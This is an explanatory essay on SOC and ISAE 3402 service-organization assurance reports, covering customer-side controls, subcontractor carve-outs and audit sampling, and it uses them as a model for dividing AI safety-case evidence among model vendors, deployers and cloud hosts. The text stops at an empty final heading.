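# Service organization assurance reports and customer-side controls as a precedent for dividing AI safety evidence

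## What a service organization report is and who relies on it

A company that hires an outside firm to run its payroll is still responsible for the wage figures in its own accounts. Its auditor has to find out whether the payroll firm, working on its own premises, calculates pay correctly and catches its mistakes. If the payroll firm has four hundred customers, four hundred auditors need the same information. The payroll firm therefore hires one independent accountant to examine its controls and produce a service organization report, which all the customers and their auditors use. A control is a procedure or technical measure meant to keep a stated objective from failing. For instance, a second clerk approves each change to a pay rate so that nobody can raise a friend's salary unnoticed.

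The arrangement exists largely to spare the provider repeated audits. CCBJ, a magazine for company lawyers, explains that it would be an undue burden on a payroll firm if every client's auditor did the same work there, so the firm contracts for one report that all its clients can use.

The customer's auditor has other options. The PCAOB, the US regulator of listed-company audits, also uses payroll as an example in its rule on outsourcing, *AS 2601*. A customer can recalculate a sample of payslips, and its auditor can test that check instead of the payroll firm's controls. How well this works depends a good deal on who initiates the transactions. If the customer initiates each one and the provider only executes and records it, the customer may be able to run effective controls of its own. If the provider also initiates them, that may not be practicable, and the auditor needs either a report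 from the provider's accountant or a visit to the provider to run the tests in person. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence must attach a reservation to the opinion on the customer's accounts or decline to give one.

### The four parties

The service organization, or provider, is the company that runs the service. The user entity, or customer, is the company that uses it. The service auditor is the independent accountant who examines the provider and signs the report. The user auditor is the customer's own auditor, who decides how much to rely on that report.

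A provider's work and its customer's can depend closely on each other, as they do in medical claims processing. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which writes the US rules for these reports, describes this example in *Introduction and Background*, the first chapter of its 2017 guide. Some employers insure their staff themselves and pay a health insurer to process the claims. Employees send their claims to the insurer, which applies each employer's rules on who is eligible and how much to pay, then sends back cost data that the employer books as an expense. That expense can be wrong because the insurer misapplied a rule or because the employer supplied the wrong one. Examining the insurer alone will not catch the second kind of error, so a report also lists the complementary user entity controls, which are the controls the provider assumes its customers operate.

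Not every supplier counts as a service organization in this sense. The AICPA excludes a bank that clears a company's cheques, because the company authorizes each payment and keeps its own record of it.

The provider hires the service auditor and chooses which type of report to commission. The people who rely on the report neither commission it nor set its scope, and the PCAOB requires the service auditor to be independent only of the provider, not of each customer. The international standard ISAE 3402, reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2010), provides a partial safeguard, though it leaves a lot to the service auditor's judgement. A service auditor must turn down an engagement whose scope is so narrow that customers and their auditors are unlikely to find the report useful, and must see a reasonable justification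 before agreeing to change the scope midway.

The user auditor cannot pass any responsibility back to the service auditor. Under the PCAOB's rule, the user auditor may use the service auditor's report as evidence but may not cite it as part of the basis for the opinion on the customer's accounts, because "there cannot be a division of responsibility for the audit". The customer's management is in a similar position. *Explaining the 3 faces of SOC* (Bourke, 2016), an accountant's guide to these reports for AICPA members, notes that a report helps a customer assess its risk but does not relieve it of responsibility for that risk. The evidence comes from two places, but the customer and its auditor each remain responsible for their own conclusion about the whole.

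The same company can be both a provider and a customer. For example, a payroll firm may rent its servers from a data centre that has its own report. The accountant who examines the payroll firm then reads the data centre's report as a user auditor would.

### What a report contains

ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2024) is one example. ANS is a British company that manages computer systems for other businesses. The document opens with a written assertion by ANS's management, followed by the service auditor's report, which contains the opinion, and then ANS's description of its own system. A Type 2 report must also describe the auditor's tests of the controls and their results.

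The provider's management writes the description, which covers what the service is, which procedures and systems deliver it, and what the controls are for. In a report under ISAE 3402, the provider also states the control objectives and, if a law or an outside body such as a user group specified them, must name who did. The provider must also identify the risks to those objectives and design controls against them. In the assertion, management states in writing that the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed, which puts the provider on record before the service auditor gives an opinion on the same matters. American accountants may not issue a report without the written assertion, according to Compact, a Dutch magazine on IT and auditing, whereas the general international standard treats it only as good practice.

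Reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion, as of a single date, on whether the description is fair and whether the controls, as designed, would achieve their objectives. A Type 2 report covers a period, which for ANS ran from 1 August 2023 to 31 July 2024, and adds an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout it.

Auditors estimate control risk, roughly the chance that a company's controls will let a material error through. The higher the estimate, the more of the figures they have to check directly. The PCAOB lets auditors use a Type 1 report to help plan an audit, but not to set control risk below the maximum, because the report covers the design of controls without testing whether they work. A Type 2 report includes such tests, and the user auditor can lower the estimate if the tests bear on figures that matter in the customer's accounts. Because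 the same report is written for several hundred readers, it may not include the tests that one of them needs.

Both types give reasonable assurance, which accountants define as high but not absolute assurance. The international framework also recognizes a weaker grade, limited assurance, but an accountant cannot issue an ISAE 3402 report on that basis. In a 2026 Journal of Accountancy podcast, *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, the AICPA vice president responsible for this field, said that a SOC 2 report offers the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. Her comparison concerns how much evidence the accountant must gather before signing, and the subject of the report is still no broader than the provider's description.

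### SOC 1, SOC 2 and ISAE 3402

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, the AICPA's name for a family of reports. A SOC 1 report, such as one on a payroll provider, covers the provider's controls that are relevant to customers' financial reporting. ISAE 3402 is the international standard for the same kind of report, and national bodies adopt it with small changes. An accountant who complies with Australia's version, the AUASB's *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organisation* (2022), also complies with the international standard.

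A customer that stores its files with a cloud company may care more about whether outsiders can get at them than about the effect on its accounts. A SOC 2 report addresses this concern by measuring the provider against the AICPA's trust services criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. The provider chooses which of the five to include. ANS's report covers only security, so a customer would learn little from it about the privacy of personal data, even if the auditor's opinion is clean.

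Accountants outside the United States issue reports comparable to SOC 2 under ISAE 3000, the general standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. No separate international standard uses the SOC 2 name, and ISAE 3402 excludes controls that have no bearing on financial reporting. SOC 3 is a short public version of SOC 2 that omits the description of the auditor's tests.

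| Report | Subject | Standard | Intended readers | Tests and results shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 1 | Controls relevant to customers' financial reporting | AT-C 320 (US) | Provider's management, customers, user auditors | In Type 2 |
| ISAE 3402 | As SOC 1 | ISAE 3402 together with ISAE 3000 | Customers and user auditors | In Type 2 |
| SOC 2 | One or more of the five trust services categories | AT-C 205 (US) | People who know the service and its controls | In Type 2 |
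| SOC 3 | As SOC 2 | AT-C 205 (US) | Anyone | No |

The AICPA restricts SOC 2 reports to readers who understand how the provider's system interacts with the customer's, what internal controls can and cannot do, and which controls are the customer's responsibility. Someone without that knowledge could easily mistake the auditor's opinion for a general statement that the provider is safe.

Companies encourage this mistake when they advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified", although no such certificate exists. A certificate would suggest that every holder had met one fixed standard, and Pawlicki objects that SOC 2 engagements differ too much for that. One provider may include a single category and another all five, and their businesses may differ greatly in complexity. A provider receives a licensed accountant's opinion on the system it has described, for a stated date or period, and the work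 needs to be repeated every year because systems change. The University of Pennsylvania (2020) similarly warns its staff that an organization can say it has undergone a SOC 1 examination, but never that it is "certified" or "compliant". According to Bourke, the AICPA also approved a logo that providers may display for a year after receiving a report, which can add to the confusion.

### From SAS 70 to SSAE 18

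People in the trade still refer to these reports by the numbers of old standards. In 1992 the AICPA issued the first of the familiar ones, SAS 70, a financial auditing standard with guidance for both the service auditor and the user auditor. Dutch accountants had worked from their own rules since the 1980s, but SAS 70 spread well beyond the United States after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made listed companies report on their internal controls, including outsourced ones. In April 2004 the controller of the US government's budget office told federal agencies that providers must give them a SAS 70 report, and that an agency running payroll for other agencies must hire an outside auditor to produce one (Springer, 2004, *Service Organization Audits*).

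Buyers then began to request SAS 70 reports for assurance the reports could not provide. CIO Insight's *Service Organization Control Reports Demystified* (2011) describes how technology and outsourcing contracts routinely required a SAS 70 report as comfort about a supplier's risks in general, although the reports were intended to focus on financial reporting. Customers had real concerns but no suitable report, so they asked for the one they knew. Buyers of AI systems could well do the same with SOC 2.

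The AICPA replaced SAS 70 with two standards, one for user auditors and one for service auditors. It issued the standard for service auditors, SSAE 16, in April 2010. The international standard-setter had issued ISAE 3402 on 18 December 2009, according to Marcum's *A new look for SAS 70 Compliance! Are you prepared?*. ISACA's *Understanding the New SOC Reports* calls SSAE 16 and ISAE 3402 virtually identical, and both took effect on 15 June 2011. The AICPA introduced the SOC names at about that time, and SOC 2 gave customers a report designed for the security questions they had been using SAS 70 to answer.

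SSAE 18, which the AICPA issued in April 2016, applies to reports dated on or after 1 May 2017. It combined the rules for all SOC reports and most similar engagements into one set. It also tightened the rules on what a report must state about the controls the provider expects of its customers and subcontractors.

In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft revision of the trust services criteria. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the draft would add guidance on AI matters such as model monitoring, prompt manipulation and data poisoning. Comments close on 15 January 2027, and if the AICPA approves the draft, it will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* that the AICPA also asked in November for views on new criteria for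 the system description.

### Model vendors, deployers and safety cases

AI raises a problem similar to the payroll one. A model vendor develops an AI model and supplies it to others. A deployer uses the model in its own setting. For example, a bank might use it to answer customers' questions, or a hospital might use it to summarize patients' notes. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

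The last few words of that definition cause the difficulty. The vendor can train a model to refuse certain requests and test how often it refuses them, but the bank decides which of its systems the model can reach and whether an employee reads the answers before they go out. The bank, in turn, can see little of how the vendor trained and tested the model. Neither can write the safety case alone, and a vendor with thousands of deployers cannot let each one inspect its work, just as a payroll firm cannot let in four hundred auditors.

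Under the accountants' solution, the provider produces evidence for its own controls once, for all its customers, and names the controls it assumes each customer operates. This works tolerably for payroll, where a customer can recalculate a payslip to check it. Many of a model's answers can't be checked this way, and a deployer that lets a model act on its own is closer to a customer whose provider initiates, executes and records every transaction. Can a model vendor give evidence for its own part, and specify precisely enough what the deployer must supply for the two together to make a safety case?

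## How a report divides controls among provider, customer and subcontractor

A provider divides up the controls by working backwards from a statement of what its service should achieve. One well-documented example is the Administrative Resource Center (ARC), a US Treasury office that keeps accounts, runs purchasing and handles personnel paperwork for other federal agencies. KPMG examined ARC's controls for the year to 30 June 2025, and the resulting Type 2 SOC 1 report appears in the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Bureau of the Fiscal Service’s Description of its Administrative Resource Center* (2025).

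### From an objective to a list of controls

ARC's second control objective is that payments other than payroll are authorized, complete, accurate, timely and documented. Providers often write such an objective by restating a risk as its opposite. In an example from ISAE 3402, the risk of recording a transaction at the wrong amount becomes the objective of recording transactions at the correct amount. In a SOC 2 report, the provider starts from its service commitments (what it has promised customers) and its system requirements (what the system must do to keep those promises). The auditor then uses the trust services criteria to judge whether the controls achieve those commitments and requirements.

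Next the provider lists its own controls. ARC pays an invoice only with the agency's approval. The electronic invoicing system rejects any invoice for more than the contract award allows. If an invoice of $2,500 or more arrives by another route and a technician enters the payment, the accounting software holds it until a more senior colleague approves it. An accountant also looks at every foreign payment before it goes out.

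ARC then has to assume all these controls work perfectly and ask how a payment could still be wrong. The official who approved the invoice might have lacked the authority, or the goods might never have arrived. Someone might also have altered the records in the accounting database, which Oracle Corporation runs for ARC. ARC's staff can't rule out any of these possibilities on their own.

Someone must therefore be responsible for each remaining condition. ARC assigns the first two to the agencies, which must keep it supplied with a list of the people who may approve invoices, and must check that invoices show the correct dates for receipt and acceptance of the goods. It assigns the third to Oracle Corporation, which must restrict access to the production systems and data. If nobody can take on a condition, the provider has to add its own control or promise less.

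According to ISAE 3402, providers usually limit their objectives to what their own controls can achieve. The exception it mentions is an objective set by a regulator, which the provider can't reword. ARC relies on its customers much more than this suggests, since 15 of its 22 objectives need something from the agencies. The other seven include backups, software changes and the handling of system errors, where ARC's work is much the same whatever an agency does.

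Under ISAE 3402, the service auditor has to check this division by comparing the provider's controls with the risks to each objective and evaluating whether the description adequately covers the customers' controls. The description must also name the objectives that the provider can't achieve alone, so that a customer can see what fails if it neglects its part. ARC prints the agencies' tasks under each objective and again in a single list.

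### What counts as a complementary user entity control

ISAE 3402 defines complementary user entity controls (CUECs) as controls that the provider assumes, in designing its service, its customers will implement. The provider must identify a CUEC in its description if the control is necessary to achieve the stated objectives. Read strictly, the definition requires a control to be necessary only for it to be listed, so an unnecessary control could still be a CUEC.

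Providers write their SOC 2 descriptions using the benchmarks in the AICPA's *2018 SOC 2® Description Criteria* (2025), and auditors use the same benchmarks to evaluate them. *Complementary User Entity Controls in SOC 2 Reports*, a short article for practitioners, quotes the AICPA's definition of a complementary user entity control (CUEC). The provider's management must have assumed, when designing the system, that customers would implement the control. The control must also be necessary, "in combination with controls at the service organization", to give reasonable assurance that the provider achieves its commitments and requirements.

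Anyone can test a draft by supposing that the customer skips a task while all the provider's controls work. If the provider could then miss its stated objective, the task is a complementary user entity control (CUEC). If the customer would only get less out of the service, the AICPA calls the task a user entity responsibility. The list of these responsibilities can be very long, so providers often put it in user manuals, and the provider's description of its system normally covers only how it communicates them.

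The AICPA's example of a real complementary user entity control (CUEC) in a SOC 2 report involves a server that the provider installs in a customer's building. The provider has committed to restricting physical access to its equipment, but the customer controls access to the room. If the customer leaves the room unlocked, the provider fails to keep its commitment, however good its own controls are.

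The AICPA expects few such cases in SOC 2 reports, because a provider can usually limit its commitments to what it can reasonably perform itself. It expects CUECs in most SOC 1 reports. One reason may be that some SOC 1 objectives include steps only the customer can take. ARC's payment objective, for example, includes authorization, and only an agency can authorize the spending of its own money. The general computer controls in the same report are closer to the SOC 2 pattern, since only one of their five objectives, the one on system access, depends on the agencies.

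Accounting firms explain the term more loosely. Wolf & Company's *Understanding Complementary User Entity Controls* describes CUECs as activities that the provider's management expects customers to implement to complement its own. Crowe's *What Are CUECs in SOC Reports and Why Do They Matter?* (2025) gives the examples of managing user access and securing laptops and other endpoints. Both firms add that these controls matter to the result. However, a provider that lists everything it expects of customers will include items that fail the necessity test.

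ATPI, a travel-booking company, lists seven CUECs in its *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025). The first is that customers should understand and comply with their contracts with ATPI, which any company could ask of any customer. The fifth is that customers should make their own plans for losing access to the service. This is sensible, but ATPI's commitment to keep the service available doesn't depend on it. The seventh is that customers should immediately report suspected security breaches, including compromised accounts. This one could well pass the test, because ATPI may have no other way to learn that a thief is using a customer's password.

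ATPI's list doesn't show which criterion each item supports, so a reader who has skimmed six items of general good conduct may well skim the seventh, which is the one that matters.

Providers have some reason to pad their lists of CUECs. If a provider leaves out a necessary control, its description is misleading and it risks losing its clean opinion. Including an unnecessary one does the provider almost no harm and might help it in a later dispute with a customer. ISAE 3402 requires the auditor to check that the description covers CUECs adequately, but this check is more likely to catch an omission than a surplus. ARC's list, which is much more specific than ATPI's, has more than fifty items, and the duty to report departing employees is fourth from the end.

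### The employee who has left

ARC's eighteenth objective is to protect its systems from unauthorized access in accordance with its policies and procedures. ARC runs the accounting system, but if a bookkeeper at one of the agencies resigns, it has no way of seeing that. Fieldguide, which sells software to auditors, says of providers in general that dismissals don't show up in their logs, so they have to leave this part of the job to the client.

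ARC requires the agency to send a formal request to close the account, and removes the bookkeeper's access within two business days of receiving it. The agency must tell ARC about departing employees in good time. The logic is a simple "and":

**Objective holds if (ARC removes access on request) AND (the agency reports the departure).**

| ARC removes access on request | Agency reports the departure | Result |
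|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | ARC closes the account within two business days of the request |
| Yes | No | The account stays open, although ARC has made no mistake |
| No | Yes | The account stays open, and an auditor testing ARC can find the failure |
| No | No | The account stays open |

The second row is the troublesome one because the agency never sent ARC a request about the bookkeeper. An auditor who samples requests and checks how quickly ARC acted on them will therefore find nothing wrong.

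The Treasury Office of Inspector General's report describes some backstops. An automated tool closes accounts in the accounting system after 90 days without use, but a former employee who logs in once a month will never trigger it. ARC also sends each agency an annual list of its users and depends on the agency to read it and respond. The former employee would still have to pass a multifactor login. Handing in the government identity card blocks one way of doing that, but the system also accepts ID.me, a commercial login service that doesn't require the card.

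Even with automation, ARC still depends on the agency. For the timekeeping system, ARC's staff close an account when they receive a personnel record showing that the employee has left. Nobody has to file a separate request, but the agency has to submit the personnel record on time, which ARC lists as another task for the agencies.

ARC also defines its own duty more precisely than the agency's. It allows itself at most two business days to close an account after the agency gives notice, but asks only that the notice be "timely". The account stays open throughout both delays. An agency that reports a resignation after three weeks can't tell from the assurance report whether it has failed to operate the control.

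The AICPA would probably classify this task differently in a SOC 2 report. *Complementary User Entity Controls in SOC 2 Reports* quotes the AICPA's reasoning on criterion CC6.2, which requires the provider to register users before giving them access and to remove their credentials when their authorization ends. The provider still meets the criterion if the customer's list of authorized users includes someone by mistake. According to the article, supplying a correct list is therefore not a CUEC, although many providers list it as one. The quoted passage doesn't mention users who leave, but the same reasoning seems to apply to them, since as far as the provider knows, the bookkeeper remains authorized until the agency reports otherwise.

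ARC lists the agency's notice as a customer control, although ARC arguably meets its own objective without it, since the objective refers to ARC's policies and procedures, and under those ARC acts on request. Listing the notice is more useful to the reader. If the agency doesn't send it, the bookkeeper's account stays open however the objective is worded. But if the provider narrows the objective to "we remove access when the customer asks", the auditor can give an opinion without mentioning the customer, who then gets no reminder of the duty and still bears the risk.

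The necessity test is therefore limited by the provider's stated objectives. It identifies which objectives depend on the customer, but not which risks the provider left out of them.

### A conditional opinion

KPMG's opinion on ARC has three parts, and the last two depend on other organizations' controls. The first is that ARC's description of its system is fair. The second is that ARC designed its controls suitably, meaning they would achieve the objectives if they worked and if agencies and subcontractors applied the controls that ARC assumed. The third is that ARC's controls worked well enough over the year to achieve the objectives, provided the agencies' and subcontractors' controls also worked.

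KPMG states that it has "not evaluated the suitability of the design or operating effectiveness" of the agencies' controls. It adds that ARC's controls may not make up for weak controls at an agency. A-LIGN, ATPI's auditor, uses nearly identical sentences in its SOC 2 opinion.

The wording is largely standard. The AICPA's SOC 2 guide includes a model, the *Illustrative Management Assertion and Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination*, for a provider that relies on controls at both a subcontractor and its customers. ISAE 3402 is weaker on this point. It requires the auditor to state that the objectives can be achieved only if the CUECs are "suitably designed or operating effectively". The "or" should plainly be "and", which is the word KPMG uses. The standard's sample reports omit this statement, and their opinions include no condition about customers. An accountant who copied a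 sample for a provider that relies on CUECs would have to remember to add the statement.

The report makes two different claims about customers' controls. The opinion states that the objective holds if the provider's controls and everyone else's controls work. The earlier paragraph on scope states that certain objectives hold only if the customers' controls work. The necessity test applies to this second claim, which is false if the list includes controls that the objectives don't need.

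The auditor tests whether the provider's controls work, and judges from the design that the objective will be met if the customer's and subcontractors' controls work too. To conclude that the objective is met, the customer therefore has to establish that its own controls work, using its own records, and that the subcontractors' controls work, using another source, usually another report.

Digital Realty's *SOC 2 Report for Data Center Services*, dated March 2024, covers 18 data centres in Düsseldorf and Frankfurt. The auditor's opinion has no such conditions about customers or subcontractors, and the report refers only to user entity responsibilities. This fits the service, because Digital Realty commits itself to things like power, cooling, fire protection and guarded doors, which it can provide without its tenants' help. The report excludes several network services from its scope. A customer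 would be mistaken to prefer Digital Realty's opinion because it has fewer conditions, since the company has promised something narrower than ARC has.

### Subcontractors and the choice of method

The provider chooses between two methods for covering subcontractors in the report. Under the carve-out method, the description covers what the subcontractor does but leaves out its objectives and controls, and the service auditor doesn't test those controls. Under the inclusive method, the description also covers the subcontractor's controls, and the service auditor tests them along with the provider's.

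"Carve-out" strictly refers to a subcontractor's controls, though people sometimes use it for the customer's controls too. The customer's controls are outside the service auditor's work, and the standard offers no inclusive method for bringing them in. A carve-out also gives the provider a duty that it doesn't have towards its customers, because under ISAE 3402 its own controls for monitoring the subcontractor stay in the description and within the audit. ARC's annual list of users works as a sort of check on the agencies, but the definition of a CUEC doesn't require a provider to check whether its customers do their part.

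American reports that use the carve-out method list complementary subservice organization controls (CSOCs), which are the controls the provider assumes its subcontractors operate. ATPI rents computing from Microsoft Azure and uses software from TripStax. It assumes, among many other things, that Azure guards its data centres around the clock, reviews every quarter who may enter them, and encrypts its backups. It assumes only that TripStax has a colleague review each code change and lets few people deploy changes. ATPI gives the relevant criterion beside each group of these assumptions, but doesn't do so in its list for customers.

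These are ATPI's assumptions, and its management states that the description does not disclose the subcontractors' actual controls. A reader who wants to know what Azure does has to read Azure's own report. ISAE 3402 requires less. It doesn't use the term CSOC, and a provider that carves out a subcontractor must identify the functions the subcontractor performs but need not describe its controls in detail.

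The strongest argument for a carve-out is that Microsoft can't let in an auditor for every company that rents its computers, but it can publish one report for all of them. But the auditor's opinion may then rest on a great deal of work the auditor never examined. According to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's report, all 22 of ARC's objectives depend on controls at Oracle Corporation, and KPMG tested none of them.

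The duty to monitor is supposed to close this gap. ATPI holds periodic discussions with its subcontractors and reviews the assurance reports on their services. Its auditor can check that these reviews took place, but that is evidence of ATPI's diligence and only indirect evidence of what happens at Azure. Much depends on how carefully ATPI reads the reports, because a subcontractor's report might cover different months or omit the service ATPI uses, and someone who only files it will not notice.

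With the inclusive method, one auditor can follow a transaction from the provider to the subcontractor and back, and the customer gets one report covering one period. But the subcontractor must accept the same duties as the provider, including describing its part of the system, identifying the risks and having a reasonable basis for a written statement about its controls. ISAE 3402 therefore says the method is generally feasible only if the two companies are related or their contract provides for it. The method makes most sense when the subcontractor does a critical part of the work and has no report of its own.

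A provider may carve out a subcontractor's controls even when the two are closely related. ARC belongs to the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, yet it carves out the payment and reporting systems that the Bureau runs. A customer agency has to look outside KPMG's report for evidence about those systems.

A provider can also start with the inclusive method and switch to the carve-out method. ISAE 3402 treats this change of scope as reasonable when, for example, the provider can't arrange for the auditor to visit the subcontractor. That seems fair to a provider with an uncooperative subcontractor, but it also lets a subcontractor with something to hide keep its controls out of the report by refusing access. The reader then learns only that the provider used the carve-out method.

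### From cloud host to hospital

A subcontractor can have subcontractors of its own. Agencies send ARC their requests through a system called oneARC, which Salesforce hosts on a platform run by Amazon Web Services (AWS). ARC's list of subcontractors in the Treasury Office of Inspector General's report includes Salesforce but not AWS. The list assigns Salesforce responsibility for physical access to the machines that run oneARC, although these are presumably in Amazon's buildings. An agency that wanted evidence about physical access to those buildings would have to look beyond ARC's report to Salesforce's, and probably then to Amazon's.

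An AI service can have a chain of the same length. Suppose a hospital uses an application to summarize patients' notes. The company that runs the application sends the notes to a model, which a vendor developed and runs on computers rented from a cloud host. The hospital is the application company's customer, the application company is the vendor's, and the vendor is the host's. Each of the three suppliers may have its own service organization report.

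The same control can have a different name in each company's report. If the cloud host expects the model vendor to manage its own staff's access, the host may list this as a CUEC. The vendor's report lists it as one of the vendor's own controls. The application company treats the vendor as a subcontractor, so it may list the control as a CSOC. Ideally, the vendor's auditor tests the control once, even if it appears in all three reports.

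Now suppose that the hospital wants to be sure that the model reading its notes is the version that passed the vendor's safety tests. A model is, in essence, a very large file of numbers, and test results for one file say little about a different one. At least four things must be true:

| Control | Who operates it | Whose report shows a test |
|---|---|---|
| The application asks for the approved version by name | Application company | Application company's |
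| The name leads to the approved file | Model vendor | Model vendor's |
| The computers load an unaltered copy of that file | Vendor assumes the host; host assumes the vendor | Nobody's |
| Outsiders can't get at the computers | Cloud host | Cloud host's |

In the third row, the successive carve-outs leave a check undone. The application company carves out the vendor and assumes that it supplies the approved model. The vendor carves out the host and lists protecting the integrity of stored files as a CSOC. The host protects its buildings and equipment but lists customers' verification of their own software and data as a CUEC. Neither the vendor nor the host compares the file in use with the file that the vendor tested.

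All three auditors could still issue clean opinions without making an error. The vendor's auditor concludes that the objective holds if the host does the check, and the host's auditor concludes that the host's own objectives hold if the vendor does it, but nobody has established that the check takes place.

If the vendor monitors the host properly, it should find the gap. It would have to check each CSOC on its list against the tested controls in the host's report. It would find no tested control for this task, and the host's CUECs would include the task as one the vendor is expected to do. The application company is less able to find the gap. Its auditor may check that it reviewed the vendor's report, but that report lists the task as the host's responsibility.

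The hospital is in the worst position, because it may not be able to get the documents. KPMG restricts its report on ARC to ARC's management, the customer agencies and their auditors. A-LIGN permits more readers for its report on ATPI, including prospective customers and business partners with enough knowledge of the service. The hospital is not a customer of the cloud host, so it would have to argue that it is a business partner.

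Using the inclusive method between the vendor and the host would close the gap, but a large host has little reason to agree to it for one customer. It is simpler for the vendor to compare the files itself each time it starts the model, and to describe this in its report as its own control. If the vendor's stated objective depends on that control, its auditor then has to test it.

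## How the provider's controls are tested, and how reliable the reports are

Suppose the model vendor compares the files itself at every start. For a Type 2 report, the vendor's auditor has to check whether this happened throughout the period, and has four ways to do so.

Inquiry means asking the engineer in charge how the comparison works and what happens if the files differ. This helps the auditor understand the control, but the engineer may describe how the procedure is meant to work rather than how it actually works. Observation means watching someone start the model and run the comparison, which proves that the control worked once, while an auditor was present. Inspection means examining the records the control left, here the log entries for past starts, which give evidence about days when no auditor was present. Re-performance means independently comparing the two files and checking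 the result against the log.

ISAE 3402 doesn't let an auditor conclude from inquiry alone that a control worked. But *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026) warns that a rushed examiner may take the client's word when more thorough work is needed.

An auditor can't fully test a control that was never used during the audit period. If the vendor had no security incident all year, the auditor can read its incident plan but can't learn whether staff would follow it. Auditors sometimes mention this in an extra paragraph next to the opinion. In *The Evolution Of SOC Reporting* (2025), Marcum expects such paragraphs to become rarer because of changes in AICPA guidance, and advises readers to ask follow-up questions when a report mentions limited testing.

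### What a sample of 25 can establish

Auditors usually test a sample of the times a manual control was performed, and 25 is a common sample size for a control performed daily or more often. Suppose an engineer runs the vendor's comparison by hand at each of 1,000 starts in a year. The auditor picks 25 starts at random and finds that the comparison was done properly in all 25.

Let *p* be the true share of starts at which the control failed. The chance of picking 25 good starts in a row is then about (1 − *p*)^25. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

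(1 − *p*)^25 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

If the control had failed at about 11% of starts, roughly 110 of the 1,000, the auditor would still have had a one in twenty chance of seeing no failures in a sample of 25. The 11% is an upper limit and not an estimate, and an auditor who knows the process may have good reasons to think the true rate is much lower, but the sample alone doesn't establish that. A sample of 25 would show no failures 28% of the time if the true rate were 5%, and 60% of the time if it were 2%.

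| Items sampled | Exceptions found | Upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11.3% |
| 25 | 1 | 17.6% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

When a sample contains no failures, dividing three by the sample size gives nearly the same answer. An AI developer who wanted to show that a filter misses fewer than one harmful request in 10,000 would therefore need to test about 30,000 harmful requests without a miss. A computer can run that many tests, but the result applies only to the kind of request the developer sampled, and users who want to get past the filter don't send it random requests.

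It also assumes that the auditor draws from a complete list. If the auditor samples the logged comparisons, the sample can't include a start at which the engineer skipped the comparison and logged nothing. The auditor needs a separate record of every start, perhaps from the computers themselves. Failures may also cluster. If the only engineer who knew the procedure was away for two weeks in August, a sample of 25 spread over the year might include one start from those two weeks or none.

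An auditor may test an automated control only once, and then test the controls over changes to the software, because the software performs the check the same way each time until somebody changes it. This is reasonable for a file comparison, but it would be a poor way to test a language model, which can give different answers to the same question.

### From an exception to a qualified opinion

When a sampled item fails the test, the auditor records an exception in the report. An exception can mean that the control failed, but it can also mean that staff did the work and kept no evidence of it, or that the provider can't show that the list it gave the auditor was complete.

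An exception doesn't automatically change the auditor's opinion. KPMG's *SOC Reporting Benchmarking* (2024) explains that auditors qualify the opinion if they conclude that the exceptions are material and affect whether the provider achieves a control objective or criterion. A qualified opinion states a reservation, for example that the controls worked except that the provider did not achieve the objective on system access. The opinion on the other objectives still stands.

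If a provider leaves a former employee's account open for three weeks, KPMG advises management to find out whether other former employees also kept their accounts, whether another control, such as a periodic user review, worked during that period, and whether anyone used the account. The answers also affect the auditor's decision. A single open account that a review caught within the month is a lapse, but the provider has hardly achieved its objective if a quarter of former employees kept their access and nobody reviewed the user list.

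Most real cases fall between these two. Auditors must explain why they qualified an opinion but not why they didn't, so the reader sees little of their reasoning. Marcum describes reports in which the auditor gave an unqualified opinion despite eight to ten exceptions, most of them under the same objective or criterion.

### What the benchmark studies found

Marcum's figures come from the 2024 SOC Benchmark Study, in which the accounting firm CBIZ CPAs reviewed 193 reports. KPMG's British firm analysed more than 400 of its own reports, issued between 2021 and 2023. About half were issued under ISAE 3402, and some under British frameworks for pension and investment firms.

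| | Marcum | KPMG |
|---|---|---|
| Reports reviewed | 193 | Over 400 |
| Qualified opinions | 10.9% | About 20% |
| Reports with at least one exception | 54.9% | 59% of Type 1, 98% of Type 2 |
| Largest source of exceptions | Business approvals and reviews, 16.5% | Management reviews, 30% |

The share of qualified opinions in the CBIZ study was up from 8% the year before, when the firm reviewed 154 reports. The number of qualified opinions rose from about 12 to 21, which could easily be due to chance. Failure to review who had access to systems became the most common reason for a qualification.

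A different mix of report types can't explain the gap between the two studies. A Type 1 report gives an auditor much less opportunity to find exceptions, and KPMG says it usually tests only one instance of each control for it. Yet KPMG's Type 1 reports contained exceptions more often than the CBIZ sample as a whole. KPMG's clients may have had worse or more complicated controls, since 60% of the reports were for financial services. Its auditors may also have looked harder than the average auditor in the CBIZ sample. Both studies count the exceptions auditors reported without checking whether the auditors were right, so a reader can't tell whether a low exception rate reflects good controls or weak testing.

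KPMG also reports that 89% of the exceptions in its operating tests concerned manual controls, and recommends more automation. That figure mostly reflects how many controls were manual, since automated controls made up only 12% to 15% of all controls in the reports and still accounted for 11% of the exceptions. System access controls were a clearer problem, making up 8% of the controls but 17% of the exceptions. Access controls would matter to an AI vendor too, since they limit who can copy or replace the model.

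The CBIZ study also counted CUECs, which the service auditor doesn't test, and found between 0 and 20 of them in 81.9% of reports. The average was 14.7 in SOC 1 reports and 8.9 in SOC 2 reports. Marcum finds it hard to imagine a modern service whose customers have no controls to run, and tells readers to investigate a report that lists none. But the AICPA expects few CUECs in SOC 2 reports, so the average there may be due more to providers' habit of padding their lists than to their dependence on customers.

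### Who pays for the report and who reads it

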